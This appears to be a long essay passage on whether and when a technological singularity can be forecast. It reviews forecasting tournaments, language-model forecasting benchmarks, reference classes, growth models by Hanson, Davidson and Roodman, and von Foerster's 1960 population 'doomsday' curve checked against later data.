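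Suppose Mira gives 0.6 and Tom 0.3 on a sixth question. If the event happens, it favours Mira's figure by a factor of two, so a reader who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right should now be about 67% confident in hers. If the event doesn't happen, it favours Tom's figure by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. If 0.6 were the correct probability for each of a series of independent events like this, it would typically take about 24 of them to favour Mira's figure by 100 to 1. Telling a correct 10% from a mistaken 5% to the same standard would take more than 200 events, and a singularity supplies one outcome at most.

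### Experts and volunteers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the 1980s. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he questioned 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and had gathered about 82,000 probabilities by 2003. A typical question had three possible outcomes: no change, more of something, or less of it. Experts did hardly better in their own fields than experts from other fields did, and they had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates. The best forecasters tended to draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book never showed experts to be as bad as chimps throwing darts, a comparison reviewers often used to summarise it.

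In 2011 IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament among five university-based groups. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, which included 199 questions. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. The first year began with 2,246 people, of whom 83% were men and 76% were American. Everyone who answered enough questions received $150 regardless of accuracy, though a leader board displayed the best scores.

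Within the tournament, the researchers randomly assigned people to training or no training, and to working alone or in a team. Other groups saw the spread of other people's forecasts or traded in a prediction market. The training took about 45 minutes. Its more successful version taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers also put 60 of the first year's top performers, whom they called *superforecasters*, into five teams of twelve.

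The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
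| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Untrained people working alone began with a score of 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got on yes-or-no questions by always answering 50%. Random assignment makes it fair to credit the training and the teams with most of the differences among the first four groups. The superforecasters' results are harder to interpret because the researchers chose them for their earlier scores and then gave them good teammates. They also revised their forecasts far more often, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first year's results had been only luck, so some of the difference was skill. But the design can't separate the effect of talent from the effects of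 good teammates and hard work.

Better methods can still lose on a particular question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of about 20% and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on the question than untrained people working alone, averaging 0.72 against 0.66, about what steady forecasts of 15% and 19% would have scored. On this question alone, training and teamwork would have appeared to make forecasts worse.

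### Whether 12% differs from 17%

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested whether forecasters can tell a 12% chance from a 17% chance, or only likely events from unlikely ones. The study took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 of the project's participants had made on 380 questions, rounded them to coarser values and scored them again. If the finer differences were noise, rounding should not have made the scores worse.

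Rounding forecasts to two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", made the average Brier score 31% worse. Using three categories made it 12% worse, and seven only 2% worse. The superforecasters' scores got much worse, by 562% with two categories and 40% with seven, partly because their scores were so low to begin with. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding to the middle of the lowest of seven categories, about 7%, multiplies the score by about thirteen, although both scores are tiny. Even so, a typical superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability. This is good evidence for Alexander's claim that percentages convey information that words like "unlikely" leave out.

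The result is weaker for small probabilities, the range that matters most for a singularity. Among participants as a whole, replacing every forecast between 0 and 14% with the middle of that range improved the logarithmic score by 7.5% on the median question, though results on the Brier score were mixed. The same rounding made superforecasters' scores much worse. So the difference between one person's 2% and another's 8% may contain no information unless they have shown that they can make such distinctions. Friedman and colleagues also warn that their participants made forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed, so the data can't settle how much precision makes sense over many years.

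### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

There is very little evidence on longer forecasts. *How feasible is long range forecasting* explains that past forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and that there is usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) had an unusual chance to gather better evidence, because Tetlock had put some long-range questions to small groups in 1988 and 1997, and the last answers could be checked in 2022.

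Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. The table compares their average Brier scores with the score from always giving the true base rate for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

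| | Share that changed | Base rate's score | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

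Scores get worse with time partly because more things change in 25 years than in 5, so the questions are harder even for someone who knows the base rate. Comparing forecasters with the base rate is therefore more informative than looking at their scores alone. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 years but only about an eighth lower at 25, and experts had no advantage. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was still only half the base rate's at 25 years. They had given an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country became a nuclear power and 9% to those in which it didn't.

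So forecasting skill can extend 25 years ahead, at least on one subject. But only three countries changed their nuclear status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the experts' success depends on very few events. Participants judged about one country a minute, on a scale that forced them to choose either 0% or 10% for anything unlikely. Zero made up 65% of their answers. Tetlock and colleagues attribute the success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

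They also fitted curves to the scores and extended them to 100 years. On borders, the forecasters would do no better than a constant 50% soon after year 50, while the nuclear experts would still beat it after a century. A constant 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. Answering zero for every country would have scored 0.12 over the 25 years, far better than the 0.25 for a constant 50%. A curve through three points, all from one period of history, is also weak support for any claim about 2097.

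### Rewarding agreement

A tournament about the year 2100 can't pay its winners on time, so *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting one another. People with strong records are split into two separate groups, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If they all expect the others to work hard and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as the Schelling point in this game, the answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

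Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper scoring rule, or a control group scored by neither method. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In another study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They converged on a ranking of the policies that Karger and colleagues think holds up in hindsight. That judgment is less certain than the experiment's result, because nobody can check it by rerunning the pandemic with different policies.

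The method can also reward people for agreeing on a bad answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once two of them have settled on one of these numbers, the third can win only by giving the same one. Karger and colleagues can rule out the low-effort answers by assuming that one person always works hard, the others know this, and everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer.

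The last assumption is doubtful for a singularity, because people who have studied the subject for years still disagree widely. Someone convinced by an argument that most of her colleagues reject would score better by predicting their forecast than by giving her own. Karger and colleagues consider a similar problem, in which a forecaster has information that others may lack, and suggest large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams do not help when everyone has read an argument and nearly everyone has misjudged it.

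In the experiment, the forecasters agreed on answers close to the truth because they knew enough about the questions. If they shared a mistake about machine intelligence, they would agree just as closely and win the same prizes. Reciprocal scoring can motivate people to state their informed opinions carefully when they would otherwise have no reason to make the effort. The validation study doesn't address whether informed opinion about 2100 is accurate.

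### Language models and forecasts of the past

Language models can answer thousands of questions in a day, so they are well suited to this research. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock works with, puts the same questions to models and to people before anyone knows the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model in its comparison, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, after adjusting for difficulty. Developers have released much stronger models since. Training on forecasting questions also helps. It brought a fairly small model, with eight billion parameters, close to much larger commercial ones in accuracy and calibration on questions about May to August 2025.

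ForecastBench avoids any risk that a model's training data contains the answers, but its organisers have to wait for events. Hindcasts remove the wait by using events whose outcomes are already known. In principle, researchers could give a model only information available in 1990, ask it about 2015, and score a 25-year forecast the same day. Wildman and colleagues (2025) built a hindcasting set called *Bench to the Future*, although it covers recent events. They stored tens of thousands of web pages for each question before the outcome, and a model can search those pages but not the live internet. The results were similar to those from forecasts of events that were still unresolved.

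Knowledge of the outcome can leak into a language model's forecasts of past events, much as it influenced the students in Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several routes in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. The model may have read about the event in training, even if its developer gives an earlier cut-off date. If it can search the web, filtering results by date doesn't solve the problem, because publishers update old pages and search engines rank them using what people now find important.

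The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose that in 2030 a researcher collects questions that already have answers, and one of them is "Will an intelligence explosion begin before 2045?" That question can have an answer by 2030 only if the explosion has begun. A model could infer the answer from the question's inclusion, without any insight into machine intelligence.

If a model's Brier score would be 0.18 without leaks, and leaks revealed the answers to one question in ten, its score would improve to about 0.162. That gain is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. Leaks are also hardest to prevent in the tests that would be most useful here. For a clean 25-year hindcast from 1990, researchers would need a model trained only on text from 1990 or earlier, and they would have to choose the questions without hindsight. Nobody in 1990 would have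 thought to ask about many of the things now considered important about 2015.

### From tournament questions to a singularity

Some forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. People who have learned to start from a base rate, avoid incoherent probabilities and change their minds in small steps can do so on any subject. The small language model's training also improved its calibration on other kinds of test. But all those tests had answers, and several differences make it much harder to extend the skill to forecasting a singularity.

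The time from now until 2100 is about 350 times as long as the average 76 days in the Good Judgment Project's data. The 25-year study covers part of that gap, but in it skill declined at different rates on two rather similar subjects. Before 2022, few people could have confidently predicted that expertise would help with nuclear weapons and not with borders. An intelligence explosion does not closely resemble either subject. Building better machines depends on engineering, as building a bomb does, but the nuclear experts knew that a bomb was possible and roughly what it took to make one.

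IARPA accepted only questions precise enough to judge afterwards, so nobody has a record on questions like "Will the world become unrecognisable?" Even a precise question may become vague before the forecast comes due. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, observes that a statistic which a government agency measures reliably today may no longer be reliable by then. World output, the measure suggested earlier for a singularity, could easily become unreliable if machines came to produce goods and services that nobody now sells.

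Feedback turned volunteers into good forecasters, or at least showed which of them already were. They saw their scores and could revise their forecasts as news came in. In the second year, every group's error fell by more than 40% between the first week and the last. Forecasters of a singularity could also revise their forecasts, but they have no earlier singularities from which to learn which news matters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to such subjects because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

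Rarity makes all this worse, because a record made up mostly of forecasts between 10% and 90% says little about whether someone can tell 1% from 0.1%. (How to score very rare events is a dispute in its own right, and it comes up again with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in the section on expert probabilities.)

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is probably the closest question to a singularity in the tournament evidence. The experts on nuclear proliferation put it at 5% within ten years, and the others put it at 13%. No one used one, so the experts scored better. If someone had used one in those ten years, the same forecasts would have given the experts the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73 when Tetlock and colleagues combine the 10-year and 25-year questions. The absence of nuclear use is weak evidence about who was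 right, since even a 5% risk every year would have left a 28% chance of no use in 25 years.

The experts gave 40% for the next hundred years and the others gave 42%, so knowing which group had the better record hardly changes the estimate for 2097. The groups might well disagree about a singularity, and a reader would then have to decide how much a record on elections and border disputes should count, which no tournament has yet measured.

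## Base rates for an event that has never happened

The best tournament forecasters start from a base rate, but no singularity has happened, so a forecaster has to use the base rate of some other kind of event. That rate can be close to zero or well above 10%, depending on the events chosen.

### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, and he asked whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should go there. Both statistics could be correct, yet they support opposite advice. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith,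 that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, if there were enough of them. For a singularity, the narrowest class has no past cases, and Reichenbach's advice doesn't settle which broader class to use.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects other interpretations of probability, not just the view that probabilities are frequencies. Someone who treats probability as credence can avoid it by allowing any coherent number. But once they claim that evidence makes one number more reasonable than another, they have to decide which evidence counts, and so they have to choose a reference class again.

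At least four classes seem plausible for a singularity:

- **New technologies.** The United States grants more than 300,000 patents a year, and hardly any have changed the growth rate of the world economy. On that count the chance is practically zero. It rises a great deal if the class includes only technologies that transformed work everywhere, but then the forecaster has picked them for having had the effect in question.
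- **Prophecies of a new age.** A class of *failed* prophecies has a base rate of zero by definition, so a fair class must include successes, such as H. G. Wells's description of atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Even a hundred failures in a row would be unsurprising if 1% of such predictions were right, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 37%.
- **Great economic transitions.** Farming and industry make two in about 12,000 years, or 1.7% per century if all centuries count equally.
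- **Ambitious research goals.** Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, lists eleven that scientists and engineers achieved, in a median time of 75 years. AI research began in 1956, so by this standard it would have about an even chance of reaching its main goal by 2031. But Davidson recognises that a list of successes is biased, and reaching the goal might not start an intelligence explosion.

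Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no suitable reference class exists. Other writers have chosen a class and tried to learn as much from it as they could.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used the great transitions. He took estimates of world output over two million years and fitted them with three periods of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time. Before them he placed the growth of animal brains, which he inferred from fossils. These figures come from his May 2000 revision:

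| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

The speed-ups are similar. If another transition comes with a speed-up matching one of these three, the economy will then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson knew this sounded fantastic, but he pointed out that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

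One of the three speed-ups compares the size of brains with the size of an economy, so the pattern in world output consists of only two ratios. The pattern also depends on the equation. Hanson tried a second model that adds exponentials together, and it needed an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. This mode splits the last jump into two smaller ones, of about fifteenfold and fourfold, and the next doubling time could then be anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson had given a range of one month to four years in a June 1998 message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*. He wrote in the abstract of the December 2000 version that history only "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

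The date is even less certain. Foraging multiplied world output by nearly 500 and farming by nearly 200, while industry had already multiplied it by almost 600 when Hanson was writing. If each mode ends after a similar amount of growth, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996. When Hanson instead counted how often each mode's own term in the equation had doubled, rather than total output, the date moved to 2067 or 2075.

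Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century, in which output grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials came close, predicting 35-fold growth, but the three-mode model he preferred predicted only 22-fold. With the parameters in his revision, the three-mode model has since overestimated growth, predicting a rise of about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, when output only doubled.

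Other economists describe the same history without any exponential modes. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If productivity stands at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. The yearly gain itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that professional forecasts also fit this pattern better than the exponential one. Using Philippon's increases as the reference class gives three transitions in under four centuries, none of them anywhere near a hundredfold acceleration.

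### Refusing every class

Yudkowsky objected to choosing classes in this way in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In psychology, an "outside view" is a forecast based on statistics about similar cases rather than the details of the case at hand. Hanson had put the singularity in a class with farming and industry, while another writer had put it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had failed. Each could accuse the other of neglecting the outside view, but neither could use it to show which class was right.

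Yudkowsky accepted the method for problems such as predicting when a student will finish an essay, because the causes of delay are similar from one essay to the next. He thought machines able to redesign their own minds would be a bigger break with the past than farming or industry, since human brains had stayed nearly the same through both.

The counterargument is that anyone can claim their case is unlike all others, and people who do are usually wrong. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was writing a school textbook with a team that expected to finish in about two years. He asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven years or more. The expert already knew this when guessing two years for their own book, which took another eight.

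A reasonable test for rejecting a base rate is whether one can name the cause that produced it and explain why that cause no longer applies. Kahneman's team could not do this, but Yudkowsky could, by pointing to the unchanging human brain. His explanation is a reason to distrust the old figure, but it doesn't supply a new one. If brains determined the pace of past growth, replacing them could make the next transition faster than Hanson's, or something else could turn out to determine the pace.

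### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson tried to use several weak reference classes at once. The event is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored how AI works and how close researchers seem to be. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since heard only how much effort researchers have made and that they have not yet succeeded.

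He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AI research, the rule assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years of failure, the rule gives AGI about a 20% chance in the following 16 years. But it would also have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, which is absurdly high for an ambitious project.

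Davidson's remedy was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. Call it f. In the version he mostly uses, the chance in the next year after n failures is 1/(1/f + n), so the chance of another failure is (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n). To find the chance of failing for m more years, one multiplies m such fractions. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving (1/f − 1 + n)/(1/f − 1 + n + m). The chance of at least one success is therefore

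P = m/(1/f − 1 + n + m).

Suppose 70 years have passed without success (1956 to 2026) and the question is about the next 20. The last column gives the figure that somebody would have calculated for the first 20 years, before any failures:

| First-year chance f | Chance in the next 20 years, after 70 failures | Chance in the first 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 20/189, about 11% | about 17% |
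| 1/300 | 20/389, about 5% | about 6% |
| 1/1000 | 20/1089, about 2% | about 2% |

Seventy years of failure are fairly strong evidence against a prediction of quick success, but almost none against a prediction that success would take centuries. At f = 1/1000, f determines nearly all of the answer. So although the formula uses AI's record, its most important input is a judgment of how hard the problem seemed before anyone had worked on it. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual explanation of the report, thought a "first trial" had no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability.

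Davidson has a partial answer. For any f, the formula gives an even chance of success within the first 1/f − 1 years, so a forecaster can forget about trials and ask how long such a project typically takes. This is easier to think about, but it is still a question about reference classes. He used four:

| Reference class | Value of f it suggests | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most informative |
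| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least relevant. He chose the four classes because he could derive a number from them, and he calls all the arguments fairly weak. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

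With yearly trials starting in 1956, that central value gives AGI a 4% chance by 2036. Davidson then defined a trial as a percentage increase instead of a year. Using increases in the total amount of research gave 8%, and using increases in the computing power used for AI gave 15%. These figures are higher because he expected both quantities to grow quickly, so many more trials would occur in the sixteen years to 2036. After weighting the methods by intuition and reserving some probability for AGI being impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

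These are probabilities of AGI, so a forecaster still needs a separate estimate of how likely AGI is to start an intelligence explosion. They also leave out everything researchers have learned from the systems they have built, a large omission in 2021 and a much larger one now. Davidson meant forecasters to start with these probabilities and then consider that evidence. Used this way, the framework mainly helps to challenge extreme views. According to Davidson, a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036 would have required somebody in 1956 to expect the project to take hundreds or thousands of years.

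### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, also for Open Philanthropy, avoided picking out separate transitions. He treated the whole of economic history as one process with random shocks. The growth rate of world output y is roughly

s·y^B + δ + a random shock,

where s reflects how much output people reinvest, δ allows for steady gains or losses, and B measures how strongly a larger economy speeds up its own growth. Without the shocks and δ, this is the hyperbolic equation from the first section, with B in place of e.

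To illustrate why growth might speed up, Roodman imagines an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

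Roodman's data begin in 10,000 BCE, when he assumes that 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, and end in 2019, with world output at $73.6 trillion. The best estimate of B is 0.55. He simulated thousands of alternative histories with the fitted equation, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he continued the simulations from 2019, output reached infinity in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years. The chance that it never would was about 1 in 10⁶⁹, assuming the equation is right.

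His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, shows how the date depends on the data:

| Data | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (Roodman's preference) | 2047 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Preferred data, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
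| Another economist's estimates of output, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Errors in the ancient figures matter surprisingly little. When Roodman shifted them all up or down, by a factor of nearly three for the oldest, the date moved by only three or four years. Recent data matter much more. A forecaster using the preferred series in 2000 would have put the explosion 31 years away, and one using it in 2019 would still have put it 28 years away. (Heinz von Foerster's similar curve for population, from 1960, belongs with the dated predictions in the next section.)

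The hindcast, which predicts later output from earlier data, is a harder test than the fit. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated output to 1820, when the Industrial Revolution was well under way. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He added the 1820 figure and repeated the test for 1870, then did the same for 1913, and output was above the 90th percentile both times. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row anywhere among his fourteen test dates would be only about 1%. At all four test dates since 1990, output was low relative to the simulations.

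So the model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and has overestimated it recently. On the smooth version of the curve, the growth rate in year t is 1/(B × (2047 − t)), which is 6.7% for 2020 and almost 9% for 2026. But world output grew by about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, and has lately grown by roughly 3% a year.

Roodman takes the result to mean that long-run growth is unstable, not that output will become infinite. He thinks AI is the most likely cause of another acceleration if the old pattern continues. When he simulated a version of the model in which production uses up natural resources, growth exploded and then output collapsed to zero. Past acceleration is therefore consistent with either a boom or a disaster, and he considers both possible.

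The weakest point is the assumption that the old pattern still holds. For most of history, extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. One commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* pointed out that this link broke when richer people stopped having more children, and thought it natural for a model of early growth to stop working at some point. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson likewise uses the fall in birth rates to explain why growth per person in the leading economies stayed constant for 150 years after world growth had accelerated for millennia. If output could pay for machines that do the work of researchers, the link might return. Roodman's curve would then help predict only what happens once such machines exist, and a forecaster would need other evidence to estimate when that will be.

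### The odds of living at a special time

The writer Freddie deBoer argues in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* that such evidence should not easily persuade anybody. Copernicus displaced the Earth from the centre of the universe, and deBoer thinks people should be just as reluctant to put their own period at the centre of history. He supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years and that a person might live for 100 of them. The chance that the most important period in history overlaps with that life is then tiny. (DeBoer gives 0.33%, but 100 out of 300,000 is 0.033%.) He accepts that some generation could live at a special time, but he would want extraordinary evidence for it, especially because people tend to exaggerate the importance of their own age.

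Scott Alexander, one of the people deBoer criticises, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that this calculation suits events that are equally likely in any century, such as asteroid strikes, but not events that people cause. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself during a false nuclear alarm in 1983, within deBoer's lifetime, and nobody thinks such a close call was just as likely in a Stone Age century. For something that depends on how many people there are, such as the birth of the greatest playwright, Alexander would count lives instead of years, and about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. For inventions, he would measure technological progress.

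World output has roughly tripled since deBoer was born. Alexander measures progress by ratios, so going from 10 bushels to 100 counts for more than going from 10,000 to 10,100. By this measure, he estimates that about 20% of all progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime. Productivity figures, which reflect the slowdown deBoer emphasises, suggest about 15%. Alexander then adopts Hanson's idea of a singularity as a transition on the scale of farming or industry. There have been two such transitions, so he doubles the 15% and gets a prior probability of about 30% that another will happen within a lifetime.

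The 30% is rough, as Alexander admits. On Roodman's figures, output has grown about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE, and a tripling is only about 10% of that growth on a logarithmic scale (log 3 divided by log 46,000). Doubling that share would give 20%. The method also assumes that the coming decades will bring as much progress as the last few did. But Alexander is right on the main point, that years are a poor unit for events that depend on what people know and can build.

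In Davidson's framework, the estimate depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BCE. If each year since then counts as one failed attempt, AGI has about a 0.2% chance by 2036, even with an optimistic first-trial probability of 1/100. If years instead count in proportion to the number of people alive, all the centuries before 1956 amount to 168 attempts, and the chance is 4.6%.

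A commenter on deBoer's essay compared his argument to using the usual rate of one crash per ten million departures to estimate a plane's risk just after a wing has come off. Evidence that strong makes the choice of base rate irrelevant, but with weaker evidence the choice can decide the answer. To reach a credence of 50%, someone who starts from Alexander's 30% needs evidence about 2.3 times as likely if a singularity is coming in their lifetime as if it isn't, while someone who starts from 0.033% needs evidence about 3,000 times as likely.

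## Dated singularity predictions checked against events

Some people have named the year of a singularity instead of giving it a probability, and a few of those years have arrived. The most precise example concerns human population rather than machines. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population figures, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. This was a singularity in the mathematical sense, and anyone could check the formula against new population figures before that date.

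### A formula for world population

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who studied self-regulating systems, began with the ordinary equation for a population of N people, dN/dt = a·N, where a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually suppose that a falls as N grows, because animals compete for food. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply for a while and then level off. Von Foerster and his two students thought people might do the reverse. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature than a smaller one. They therefore supposed that a rises with N:

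a = a₀·N^(1/k), so dN/dt = a₀·N^(1 + 1/k).

This is the hyperbolic equation from the first section, with 1/k in place of e. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite.

Von Foerster and his coauthors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and used least squares to find the constants t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, K = 179 billion and k = 0.990. The typical error was about 7%. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was November 13.

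In 2000, for example, 26.87 years remained. Raising 26.87 to the power 0.990 gives 26.0, and 179 billion divided by 26.0 is 6.9 billion. The table compares such values with the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, in billions:

| Year | Formula | UN figure | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −11% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | +12% |
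| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | +237% |

The 1960 formula gives a world population of 205 billion for the start of 2026. In October, Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the actual population at about 8.3 billion.

### When the population left the curve

For three decades the formula's population figures were too low. Stuart Umpleby, who also worked on self-regulating systems, wrote a letter to *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall found that the formula had been more accurate than the usual demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026*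 (2026), population fell behind the formula around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still slightly ahead in 1994. The UN figures cross the formula's curve at about that time.

The growth rate began to fall much earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* gives a peak of about 2.3% a year in 1963, while Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, gives 2.1% in 1968. In the formula the growth rate is k/(t₀ − t), which can only rise. It is 1.5% for 1960, 2.1% for 1980 and 3.7% for 2000. Real growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required, so the population built up a lead over the forecast that lasted until the 1990s. Somebody who checked only the totals in 1990 would have called the forecast a success, even though growth had begun to slow more than twenty years before.

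Von Foerster wrongly assumed that the population's growth rate, a, rises with its size, N. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that population had grown because fewer children died, not because people were having many more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer. Von Foerster's other main assumption, that technology would keep feeding a growing population, has held up much better.

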